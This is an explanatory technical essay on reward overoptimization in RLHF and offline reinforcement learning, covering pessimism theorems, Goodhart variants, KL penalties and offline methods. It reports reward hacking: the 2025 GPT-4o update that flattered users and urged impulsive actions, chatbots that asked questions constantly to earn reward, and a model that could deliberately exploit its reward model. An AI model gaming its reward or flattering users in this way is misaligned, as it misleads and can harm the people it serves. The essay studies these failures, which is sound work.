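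*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, tries to improve the reward model using existing preference labels. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences perfectly, so training has to trade accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others. Standard training favors the starting model's typical responses. Even with unlimited comparisons, it may not produce the best reward model for the responses the policy produces later.

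The researchers therefore give each old comparison a weight equal to the product of two ratios, one per response. Each ratio is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting model. If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write one response and three times as likely to write the other, the comparison has a weight of 6. They fit a new reward model with these weights, continue training the policy, and repeat. In each round they also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one.

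Their gold model had 8 billion parameters. Summaries by a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6 percent of the time with three reward models in succession, averaged over three random seeds. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 80.5 to 89.6 percent. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preference judgments instead of the gold model, the win rate was 57.0 percent with ordinary PPO and 70.4 percent with three reward models.

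The experiments are good evidence that the method works on these tasks, but only weak evidence that it works because the reweighting corrects the reward model for changed responses. In a comparison with a single seed, ordinary PPO won 59.6 percent of the time and the full method 71.7 percent. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5 percent, about two-thirds of the full gain. The reweighting was also extremely mild. The raw weights vary too much to be usable, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.014. Flattening the weights less, with powers up to 0.03, gave no consistent improvement.

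### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Overoptimization also affects products, where no gold model is available. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

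One of several changes in the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI said that such ratings can favor agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Lambert guesses that reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever reward is easiest to raise.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations found no problems, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but no evaluation used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because the users had responded well. The metrics for such user trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just been added to the reward, so these trials can't reliably detect a policy that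 has learned to please raters at the expense of being useful.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no training curves. It is therefore unclear whether the model first improved and then got worse, as in the gold-model experiments, or whether the new mix of rewards made it worse from the start.

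## Do the two failures have the same form?

When a decision takes one step, an actor that exploits its critic and a language model that exploits its reward model lose value in the same way. The loss comes from the learned score overrating the trained policy, underrating the best policy, or both. Theorems from offline reinforcement learning about controlling these errors therefore also apply to RLHF if their assumptions hold there.

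### Splitting the loss

Let J(π) be the true expected reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) its expected reward according to the learned score. Training picks the policy π̂ with the highest Ĵ, while π* is the policy with the highest J. The loss is the difference in their true rewards:

J(π*) − J(π̂)

= [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)] + [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)]

≤ [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)] + [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)]

The second line only adds and subtracts the two learned scores. Its last bracket can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest learned score, so dropping it gives an upper bound. That bound is the overrating of π̂ plus the underrating of π*.

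In the earlier example, a recorded action is worth 10 and has an accurate estimate, while an unrecorded action is worth 8 but has an estimate of 13. The learner picks the unrecorded action and loses 2. The overrating is 5, the underrating is 0, and the omitted bracket is 10 − 13 = −3.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a version for multi-step decisions, in which the errors add up along the paths the two policies take. They call the overrating "spurious correlation" because the chosen policy and the errors both depend on the same dataset. For a policy fixed in advance, unbiased errors would average to zero over many possible datasets, but π̂ is subject to the selection bias described earlier.

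Their simplest example is a bandit, a problem with a single state that ends after one action. The learner estimates each action's reward by averaging its recorded rewards, which have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The error in the estimate then has a standard deviation of 0.1 for an action with 100 records and 1 for an action with one. An action can therefore have the highest estimate merely because it has few records.

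By the same arithmetic, the change in true reward between two moments in training is the change in the learned score minus the change in overrating. The true reward therefore falls exactly when overrating grows faster than the score, and this is when overoptimization begins. In the first section's example, the proxy score rose by 1, from 2 to 3, while overrating grew by 1.3, from 0.4 to 1.7, so the true value fell by 0.3, from 1.6 to 1.3.

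### What pessimism removes

Suppose we have a bound b on the error of each estimate, large for poorly recorded actions and small for well-recorded ones. If the learner maximizes the estimates, its loss is at most the average b under π̂ plus the average b under π*. Nobody knows beforehand which policy will be π̂, so a guarantee requires the average b to be small under every candidate policy.

A pessimistic learner maximizes the estimate minus the error bound b. This lowered score never exceeds the true reward, so it can't overestimate the learned policy π̂. It can underestimate the best policy π* by up to 2b, because the estimate may be too low by b and the learner subtracts another b. The loss is therefore at most twice the average b under π*, and errors on other policies don't affect this bound. Jin and colleagues prove the same result for multi-step problems, with the bounds summed along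 the best policy's path.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures coverage by dividing how often a policy takes an action in a state by how often that state-action pair occurs in the data. A policy's coverage number C is its largest such ratio, so a high C means poor coverage. Single-policy coverage requires a low C only for the best policy or another benchmark policy, while all-policy coverage requires it for every policy. For example, if the best action of a bandit makes up half of the dataset and 999 other actions share the rest equally, C is 2 for the best policy and 1,998 for a policy that always takes one of the other actions.

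With rewards between 0 and 1, one pessimistic algorithm for bandits has an expected loss of at most a constant times √(C ln(2NA)/N), where N is the number of records, A is the number of actions, and C is larger when the records cover the best policy less well. Poor coverage of the other actions doesn't affect this bound, and the number of actions enters it only through the logarithm.

To illustrate the problem with plain maximization, they use a best action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and other actions that give 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Suppose there are nine of these others, each recorded once, and 900 records of the best action. There is a 92 percent chance that at least one of the nine has an estimate of 1 and so beats the best action. Their penalty for an action with N(a) records is √(ln(2A/δ)/(2N(a))), where A is the number of actions and δ is the accepted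 chance that some bound fails. At δ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.05 for the best action and 1.63 for each of the others. Subtracting it leaves the best action with a score of 0.45 and the others with at most −0.63.

More data doesn't rule out such cases. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every dataset size of 500 or more, there is a bandit in which choosing the action with the highest average reward in the data loses at least 0.29 in expectation, even though the best action makes up at least 91 percent of the data.

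Pessimism can't supply missing information about the best policy, and Jin and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid all of the loss this causes. But even if the best action is absent from the data, the pessimistic learner is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

Pessimism can also be excessive. As the penalty grows, the learner chooses the most frequently recorded action, which amounts to imitation. This works well if the best action makes up more than half of the dataset. When it makes up two-thirds of 100 records, the bound on imitation's expected loss is about 0.003, compared with roughly 0.12 for pessimism, ignoring constants and logarithms. But imitation fails completely when another action is more common. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for a bandit, no single setting of their penalty is optimal in both cases. With two or more states,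 their algorithm is optimal up to logarithms at any level of coverage.

### RLHF as an offline contextual bandit

The one-step form of RLHF is a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context (the prompt) and then chooses an action (the response). While the reward model stays fixed, RLHF is offline with respect to the true reward. The policy writes new responses throughout training, but only the reward model scores them, so all the evidence about the true reward comes from the original human comparisons.

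*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses this equivalence to apply pessimism to RLHF. Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, such as the outputs of a language model's second-to-last layer. Fitting the weights to n comparisons by maximum likelihood gives an error that shrinks roughly as √(d/n) when measured only in the directions the comparisons cover. The fitted reward model can therefore be accurate on responses like those in the data even though the policy that maximizes it is bad. In an example with four actions, this policy has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for any n above 1, while the loss of the pessimistic version shrinks as 1/√n.

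Comparisons can make a rarely seen response look even better than recorded rewards can. Suppose people have compared responses A and B thousands of times, and A is truly one point better. They have compared a third response, C, with B only once, and C is truly one point worse than B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, C has a 27 percent chance of winning that comparison. If C wins, maximum likelihood pushes its score above B's without limit, because a larger lead always makes the single recorded win more probable. Only a cap on the weights, such as the one Zhu and colleagues assume, stops the score from growing. A policy that maximizes the fitted score then chooses C, which is truly two points worse than A, however many times people compared A with B.

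Coverage also has a slightly different meaning here, because comparisons show only differences in reward. If every recorded pair contains two long answers, the dataset provides no evidence about whether long answers are better than short ones, even if it contains thousands of long answers. The theorem therefore measures how well the recorded differences cover the gap between the best policy's responses and some reference point.

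The pessimistic policy maximizes its worst-case expected reward over all weights consistent with the comparisons. Nobody can compute this set exactly for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations from offline reinforcement learning, and argue that their analysis also gives a reason for the usual penalty on drift from the starting model, because the penalty keeps the policy where the data provide coverage.

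That argument supports staying near the data more than it supports the KL penalty in particular. The penalty in the theorem depends on what the comparisons leave uncertain, whereas KL divergence depends only on the two policies' probabilities. Two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy add the same amount to the KL penalty even if people have compared one of them a thousand times and the other never. Chi-squared divergence, which averages squared probability ratios, is closer to the coverage number C. The theorem is therefore compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty gave no better gold score at a given distance.

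### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The decomposition shows how much loss overrating causes, but not what causes the overrating. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail under optimization: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates is the same kind of mistake, and both critics and reward models are subject to it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the list, objects that regressional Goodhart is just unavoidable error and misses the point of Goodhart's law, which is about things going unexpectedly wrong.

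The objection is reasonable if the noise is normal and equally large everywhere. Harder selection then keeps improving the true result, as in the earlier example with reward models, though the gain is smaller than expected. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that noise can do damage when its distribution has a heavy tail. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extremely good outcomes, the highest scores mostly reflect errors, and among those top scores a higher score goes with a lower true value. Normal noise can also do damage if its size varies, as in the example with values of 10 and 8.

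"Embedded Agency" calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, with Bayes' rule as the method. Suppose a learner expects unrecorded actions to be worth 8, with a standard deviation of 1, and knows that its estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2. It should revise an estimate of 13 down to 9, so it would correctly stay with the recorded action, which is worth 10. This works only if the learner knows how large its errors are.

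Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leaves the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. "Embedded Agency" likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The second agent in Hopper is a clear case of extremal Goodhart because it moved to actions that the expert never took. Gao and colleagues explain the falling gold score for text in the same way, as the result of responses becoming unlike the proxy's training data. Extremal Goodhart is probably the main source of overrating in both failures, though noise usually also affects the ratings of rarely recorded actions.

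The pessimism theorems deal with extrapolation largely by assumption. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, a learner can calculate a bound on the error in its score, even for a response unlike any in the data. If the relation between features and reward changes outside the data, that bound may be too small, and the proof no longer applies. Jin and colleagues' general theorem also assumes a valid error bound. They construct one only for environments with a linear structure, and for a deep network, finding one is most of the problem.

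Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. It fits reward models well. In Gao and colleagues' example, informative answers are both longer and better, so a policy rewarded for length can add words without adding information. They expected causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart in their graphs.

Confounding can mislead a critic, even though a critic seems less exposed because it predicts the results of actions, which are interventions. The behavior policy that chose the actions in its data may have used information that the dataset doesn't record. Imagine that half of a hospital's patients are robust and half are frail. Robust patients survive 90 percent of the time with medicine and 85 percent with surgery, and frail patients 60 and 55 percent. Doctors operate only on the robust patients, but the records don't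 include robustness. In the data, 85 percent survive surgery and 60 percent survive medicine, so the critic rates surgery 25 points higher even though it is 5 points worse for both groups. An actor that maximizes this critic operates on all patients, which lowers overall survival from 72.5 percent under the doctors' policy to 70 percent.

More records of the same kind wouldn't help. A penalty for rare actions wouldn't help either, since both treatments are common in the data. Jin and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that outcomes depend only on the recorded state and action. That assumption is safe for a simulated robot whose full state is in the dataset, but much less safe for medical records. Causal Goodhart can therefore affect a critic, but it doesn't explain the failures in Hopper or Atari.

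*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes adversarial Goodhart as occurring when adversaries try to game the proxy. An ordinary actor doesn't fit this description because it has no separate goal and no model of how the critic works, though its behavior can resemble deliberate exploitation. It does influence its critic through bootstrapping, but this requires no strategy. Someone who planted false transitions in the dataset would be a real adversary, but the experiments study a different problem.

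A language model could in principle work out what its reward model favors and write text to exploit it, which is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues didn't expect to see this in 2022 because their models weren't capable enough, and they warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that were. Its absence from their results is therefore not evidence about current models.

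### When the reward itself is wrong

True reward can also fall without any estimation error. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied small environments with known rules, such as grids, trees and randomly generated transitions. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and created a series of proxies by mixing in more and more of the other. They then computed policies for each proxy using value iteration, an algorithm that solves the Bellman equation step by step, and varied how strongly these policies favored high-value actions over random behavior. They used no dataset or learned critic, so the values were accurate for the proxy, and the only error was in the proxy itself.

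Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases. This percentage depends on the environments and rewards the researchers chose to sample, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. The result does show that overoptimization is common even without errors from missing data. Overoptimization was milder when the policies were more short-sighted.

They describe each policy geometrically, by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. If the angle between the true and proxy rewards is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first improves both. When the policy reaches a face, it can only continue along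 that face, which may lower the true reward.

For example, suppose a robot starts out idle and has 10 hours a day to collect cans. It finds two cans per hour in offices and one per hour in kitchens, but a faulty proxy gives one point per office hour and two per kitchen hour. The steepest way to raise the proxy is to add two kitchen hours for every office hour. The robot's day is full when it spends 3.3 hours in offices and 6.7 in kitchens, and it then collects 13.3 cans. From then on, it can raise the proxy only by replacing office hours with kitchen hours. When it spends all 10 hours in kitchens, the proxy has risen from 16.7 to 20, but the robot collects only 10 cans.

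Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The rule takes an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops training once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, the angle is about 37 degrees and the threshold is 1.34. The gain is 2.24 at first and 0.71 once the day is full, so training stops with the robot at 13.3 cans.

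The rule is another form of pessimism because it stops when any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall. It prevented every fall in their experiments, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires a reliable value for θ, which a developer would have to estimate from human judgments or another independent measure. Zhu and colleagues also consider a worst case, but their set of possible rewards comes from the comparisons and shrinks as people make more comparisons.

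A rise and then a fall in true reward doesn't by itself show that a learned score failed for lack of data. In most offline reinforcement learning experiments, the recorded rewards are correct by definition, and the errors are in the critic's estimates. A reward model may estimate people's ratings badly, and the ratings may themselves be a poor measure of what is useful. Better data coverage reduces the estimation error, but it can't correct ratings that favor flattery.

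## What happened when one dialogue system showed both failures?

One chatbot experiment had both a poorly chosen reward and a critic that estimated it badly. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots offline on recorded conversations and compared several ways to stop them from exploiting their critics. Penalizing KL divergence from a pretrained language model worked best. OpenAI researchers adopted the penalty later that year, and it became a standard part of RLHF.

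### The conversations and the rewards

The dataset contained 14,232 exchanges, each a user's message and a chatbot's reply. Each word of a reply was an action chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000. Replies had at most 30 tokens, so the data held at most about 427,000 actions, or 21 per vocabulary word across all conversations. The critic therefore had no data on nearly all of the choices it had to score. In the earlier model of independent errors, the highest estimate among 20,000 equally good actions is too high by about 4.0σ, compared with 2.5σ among 100.

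The researchers wrote formulas for signs of a good conversation and added them up with fixed weights, instead of training a reward model on human comparisons. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a larger follow-up, describes these formulas. Some measure the user's reaction, such as the number of words in the next message, strings like "ha" and "lol", and positive sentiment as scored by a network trained on emojis in tweets. Another gives the chatbot 0.5 points if its reply contains a question word and 0.5 more if it contains a question mark, because asking questions is part of good listening.

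### The training methods

The baseline, Batch Q, was ordinary Q-learning on the fixed dataset, with training targets that use the highest estimated value of any next word.

A second version made these targets pessimistic using dropout, which switches off a random part of a network. It ran the target network five times, with different parts off each time, and used the lowest estimate. If the estimates are normally distributed with standard deviation s, this lowers the target by an average of 1.16s. Even if s were as large as the critic's error σ, the correction would offset less than a third of the 4.0σ selection bias. The correction also wouldn't change which word looks best if s were the same for every word, so the method helps only if the runs disagree more about words that the critic overrates.

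The third version, discrete batch-constrained Q-learning (DBCQ), adapted a method by Fujimoto and colleagues. It draws several candidate words from a model of likely actions and picks the one with the highest estimated value. For a fair comparison, the researchers used the pretrained language model to propose candidates and also used the dropout minimum in DBCQ.

The KL-control versions put the language model into the objective itself:

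maximize E[r]/c − KL(π ‖ p)

Here p is the pretrained model and c is a constant. Multiplying every term by c gives the RLHF objective from the first section, with β = c and p as the reference policy. For each word, the penalty adds log p − log π to the reward. Suppose the policy gives a word a probability of 0.8. The added term is −1.4 if the pretrained model gives that word a probability of 0.2, and −9.0 if it gives 0.0001. With c = 2, the value used in the follow-up, the less likely word would need about 15 more points of reward to offset its larger penalty.

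One KL version kept the maximum over next words. The other, called Ψ-learning, replaced it with a soft maximum. If G is the estimated value of a word without the log-probability term, the value of the next state becomes

log Σ p(a′ | s′) e^G(s′, a′)

If every word is truly worth 0 but the critic overrates one by 5, the ordinary maximum adds the full 5 points to the training target. The soft maximum adds only 0.015 if the word's probability under the pretrained model is 0.0001, but 3.4 if that probability is 0.2. The penalty therefore protects well against overrated words that are unlikely in the context, but much less against likely ones. In practice, the protection is less exact because the Ψ-learning network must also learn the log-probability term.

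### What people thought of the chatbots

In the 2019 study, 90 online workers chatted with the trained models and gave 718 sets of ratings. They rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, so totals could range from 5 to 35. The 2020 follow-up reprints the totals and adds one for the pretrained model. It also reports a second study with 45,179 exchanges, a smaller pretrained model and a somewhat different mix of rewards. In that study, 80 workers gave 600 ratings.

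| Model | Total rating, first study | Total rating, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 16.03 ± 1.93 |
| Batch Q | 11.91 ± 1.58 | 8.70 ± 0.97 |
| Batch Q with dropout minimum | 11.07 ± 1.82 | 9.38 ± 1.31 |
| DBCQ | 10.58 ± 1.55 | 10.17 ± 1.29 |
| KL-control, ordinary maximum | 13.98 ± 1.81 | 12.18 ± 1.59 |
| KL-control, Ψ-learning | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 11.30 ± 1.63 |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. The KL-control models had the highest ratings of the trained models in both studies. In the second study, their advantage over the Batch Q models and DBCQ was statistically significant.

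The dropout minimum alone didn't clearly help. Its total in the first study is lower than Batch Q's reported 11.91, but Batch Q's five scores add up to 10.92, so the reported total may be a misprint. Either way, the difference is well within the margin of error, as is the small improvement in the second study.

The researchers also chose which training checkpoints to test by chatting with the models, which makes the exact differences less reliable. Still, the advantage of the KL penalty appeared with two pretrained models and two datasets.

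### A bad reward or a bad critic?

The two errors can be told apart by asking whether a perfect critic would have led to the same behavior. Batch Q learned to ask questions constantly. A perfect critic could easily have led to this too, because a question in every reply earns the full question reward. A program can check for question words and question marks without any estimation error, so the fault lies in the choice of reward, since people like being asked about themselves but not in every sentence.

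Batch Q also filled its replies to the maximum length. Jaques and colleagues describe this as part of the same exploitation, but none of the rewards they optimized directly favors longer replies by the chatbot. Long replies may have increased reward indirectly, for example by drawing longer answers from users, but an error in the critic is at least as plausible. The follow-up used a discount factor of γ = 0.5 per word, so if a reward arrives at the end of a reply, each extra word halves the reward's value at the start of the reply.

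Batch Q produced some phrases that made little sense, such as "where did you say to me?" The researchers attribute them to the critic's poor estimates for words outside the data. A single chatbot could therefore exploit both its reward and its critic in the same conversation.

DBCQ's output was incoherent in a different way. In the second study, it had the lowest fluency score (1.49) but, among the models trained on the combined rewards, the highest diversity score (3.22). Batch Q scored 2.85 for fluency and only 1.15 for diversity. The researchers explain that DBCQ's critic doesn't include the language model's probabilities. As its Q-estimates drift away from the pretrained model, they become unrealistic even for words that the pretrained model proposes, and DBCQ then selects strange words. DBCQ also elicited the weakest user reactions in the second study, so it failed to earn even the rewards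 it was supposed to maximize, which suggests that the critic was at fault.

Even when all the candidate words come from a language model, drawing many of them gives unlikely words many chances to appear. Suppose that in each position the critic overrates a group of words with a combined probability of 5 percent. If the method draws 10 candidates, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one comes from this group. A ten-word reply would then contain about four badly chosen words, and each would make the context for the next choice stranger. The researchers also had to leave out a part of the original method that works only with continuous actions, and they note that this part may be important for performance.

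Bootstrapping probably played a smaller part in the dialogue system than in Hopper. In the earlier model, a constant overestimate δ grows to 99δ at γ = 0.99 but only to δ at γ = 0.5. This fits Ostrovski and colleagues' finding that selecting among poor estimates can ruin a policy without runaway values.

The KL penalty also seems to have greatly reduced the damage from the badly chosen reward by keeping the policy near ordinary language. In the first study, a KL-control model rewarded only for asking questions had a total rating of 14.71, about the same as with the full set of rewards. Its fluency score was 4.31, close to the pretrained model's 4.34. The comparison with Batch Q is indirect because Batch Q had no matching version trained on questions alone.

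### Better reactions, lower ratings

Users rated the pretrained model higher than any of the trained ones. In the second study, user reactions, measured in standard deviations from the average, rose from −0.04 with the pretrained model to 0.25 with Ψ-learning, while the total rating fell from 16.03 to 11.30. Ratings also fell in the first study, but reactions rose only from −0.05 to 0.03, and Batch Q with the dropout minimum also reached 0.03.

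This resembles overoptimization, with the measured reactions as the proxy and the ratings as a better measure of the true objective. But the studies compare finished models rather than following one model through training, so the ratings may have fallen from the start. Stopping earlier might not have produced a better chatbot than the pretrained one.

The largest drop in the second study was in diversity. The trained models repeated themselves more, even though rewards for avoiding repetition made up 30 percent of the total weight. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small dataset led the models to concentrate on a narrow range of successful conversations. When a KL-control model was trained only on the rewards for avoiding repetition, its rating rose to 15.48, the best of any trained model and close to the pretrained model's. The KL penalty kept the text plausible but couldn't make up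 for a poor mix of rewards.

The penalty also measured distance from one pretrained model, not from the recorded conversations. More than 40 dialogue models with different designs and training data had written the replies in those conversations, so a new reply could be ordinary English and still be unlike anything users had reacted to. The researchers preferred the pretrained model as a reference because it modeled language better than any model they could train on the small dataset.

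### From melodies to RLHF

The objective came from earlier work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow rules of music theory. They penalized KL divergence from a fixed copy of the original network because they didn't fully trust handwritten rewards and wanted to preserve what the network had learned from real songs. The share of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63.3 percent to 0.02 percent with Ψ-learning, and listeners preferred the new melodies.

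The same paper contains an early case of reward exploitation, in a second experiment where the network wrote chemical formulas for drug-like molecules. The researchers noticed that the network could raise its reward by repeatedly writing the single letter "N" or long chains of carbon atoms, so they added penalties for both. The final model still tended to produce simple molecules. It scored better on ease of synthesis and on logP, which measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in an oily solvent than in water, but its average drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, even though drug-likeness was part of the reward.

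*Sequence Tutor* builds on KL control, a branch of control theory that Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and others had already developed. In the original Ψ-learning, the policy stays close to its own previous version. G-learning, a related method from 2015, penalizes distance from a uniform policy to reduce overestimated Q-values. Jaques and colleagues replaced these references with a fixed pretrained model. The 2019 chatbot paper kept the objective but used it for a new purpose, reducing extrapolation error in offline learning. Henderson and colleagues had already combined reinforcement learning with supervised learning in 2008 to keep a dialogue policy near its data, in work that Levine and colleagues list as an application to flight booking.

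In their RLHF paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) say their KL constraint follows both the music paper and the chatbot paper. They kept the fixed pretrained reference and the direction of the divergence, but not the Q-learning critic or the handwritten rewards. Instead, they used PPO to train a GPT-2 model against a reward model learned from human comparisons, an approach they took from Christiano and colleagues (2017). They also cite a concurrent paper by Böhm and colleagues, who independently trained a summarizer on a reward learned from human evaluations.

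Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It encourages varied output, keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, and keeps the text coherent when people are judging only its style. The second reason applies the argument about extrapolation error to reward models. In some runs they also adjusted β automatically to hold the policy at a chosen divergence, such as 10 nats for positive sentiment. Without the penalty, a model trained to write positive text produced strings of repeated words and punctuation.

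In the same project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left in place the penalty that kept the model close to natural language. Human labelers were told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write it in response to any prompt. The penalty kept the text fluent but didn't stop the model from producing the content that labelers would rate lowest.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) kept the penalty but measured drift from a model already fine-tuned on summaries. Later papers credit the idea differently. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) cites Ziegler and colleagues for it, while *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) also cites the music and chatbot papers. Current token-level implementations still use the same log-ratio for each word, according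 to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, though the reward model's score usually comes only at the end. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) returns to Q-learning for RLHF and compares it with PPO on summaries and dialogue.

Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026, but *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some large training runs for reasoning now leave it out. One of the paper's examples uses rule-based rewards, which remove the errors of a learned reward model but can still reward the wrong thing, as the chatbot's question rule did.

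## How does staying close to the data limit exploitation?

Most offline methods limit exploitation by keeping the actor near the recorded actions or by lowering the critic's estimates for other actions. They differ in how far they let the policy improve on the behavior policy.

Suppose a state has three actions, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 10 and 0. The behavior policy is a poor demonstrator that takes A 89.9 percent of the time, B 10 percent and C 0.1 percent, so it earns 2.8 on average. The critic estimates A and B correctly but rates C at 15, because C is so rare in the data. An unconstrained actor chooses C and earns nothing.

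### Matching the behavior policy's probabilities

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combined several earlier methods into one framework, called behavior-regularized actor-critic (BRAC). The actor maximizes

E[Q(s, a)] − α × D(π, π_b)

Here π_b is the behavior policy, D measures the difference between two policies, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Since π_b is usually unknown, a common substitute is a second network trained to imitate the recorded actions.

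If D is the KL divergence, the best policy has the same form as in RLHF, with weights of e^(Q/α) instead of e^(r/β). With α = 10, the policy in the example still takes A 80 percent of the time and earns only 3.6. With α = 2, it takes B 78 percent of the time and earns 8.0. With α = 1, it takes the overrated action C 60 percent of the time and earns only 4.0. The policy can't earn more than about 8.1 at any α, because a penalty weak enough to let it take B all the time also lets it take C.

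BRAC can also include the penalty in the critic's training targets, which become

r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α × D(π, π_b)]

with D measured in the next state. This version, called a value penalty, also limits how far errors spread through bootstrapping. In the earlier model of bootstrapping, the accumulated excess falls from γδ/(1 − γ) to γ(δ − αD)/(1 − γ), so a penalty as large as the extra overestimate δ cancels it.

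Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the idea to one extra term. They started with TD3, a standard online actor-critic algorithm whose policy outputs a single action for each state, and changed the actor's objective to

maximize E[λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²]

where a is the recorded action. Training a policy to copy recorded actions is also known as behavior cloning, so the method is called TD3+BC. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average absolute value of Q, which keeps the balance between the two terms about the same whether rewards are large or small.

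If the critic's estimate rises in a straight line with slope g, the best action is a + λg/2, where a is the action in the data and λ is the weight on the critic's estimate. When Q averages 100, λ is 0.025, so a slope of 10 moves the action by 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1. The policy can still move toward an action the critic overrates, but reaching a distant one requires a steep slope because the penalty grows with the square of the distance.

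The squared penalty can favor a bad action when the data contain several good but different actions. If half of the drivers in a dataset avoid an obstacle by steering at −0.8 and half by steering at 0.8, the average penalty is lowest at 0, and a car steered at 0 hits the obstacle.

### Constraining only the support

The support of the behavior policy is the set of actions it could take. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) argue that a learned policy should stay within this set but be free to assign any probabilities to the actions in it. If the behavior policy acts almost at random, a learned policy that matches its probabilities will too, even when the data are good enough to learn a much better one.

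Their method, BEAR, aims for policies that satisfy

π(a | s) = 0 whenever π_b(a | s) < ε

With ε = 0.01, this rule excludes C in the example and allows A and B. The actor can then choose B every time and earn 10, even though the demonstrator rarely chose it. Raising ε to 0.2 leaves only A, so the policy earns 2, while lowering it to 0.0005 lets the actor choose C again.

Kumar and colleagues prove a bound that describes this trade-off. In simplified notation, the expected loss is at most

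γKδ/(1 − γ)² + L/(1 − γ)

Here δ is the critic's error on the allowed actions. K measures how much more often the allowed policies can visit certain states than those states appear in the data, and equals 1 if the data come from a single policy and only that policy is allowed. L is the value lost per step when the constraint excludes the best action. Allowing more actions reduces L but tends to increase K and δ. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 9,900Kδ + 100L, so small errors in the critic can outweigh a fairly large loss from excluding good actions.

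The same paper gives an example on a grid where the goal is in the bottom-left corner. The behavior policy usually walks to the bottom-right, with occasional random moves. Without a constraint, large errors spread from rarely visited parts of the grid into well-covered ones. If the critic evaluates only the behavior policy, the errors spread less, but the resulting policy is biased toward the wrong corner. A support constraint keeps most errors in the rarely visited parts and still allows a route to the goal.

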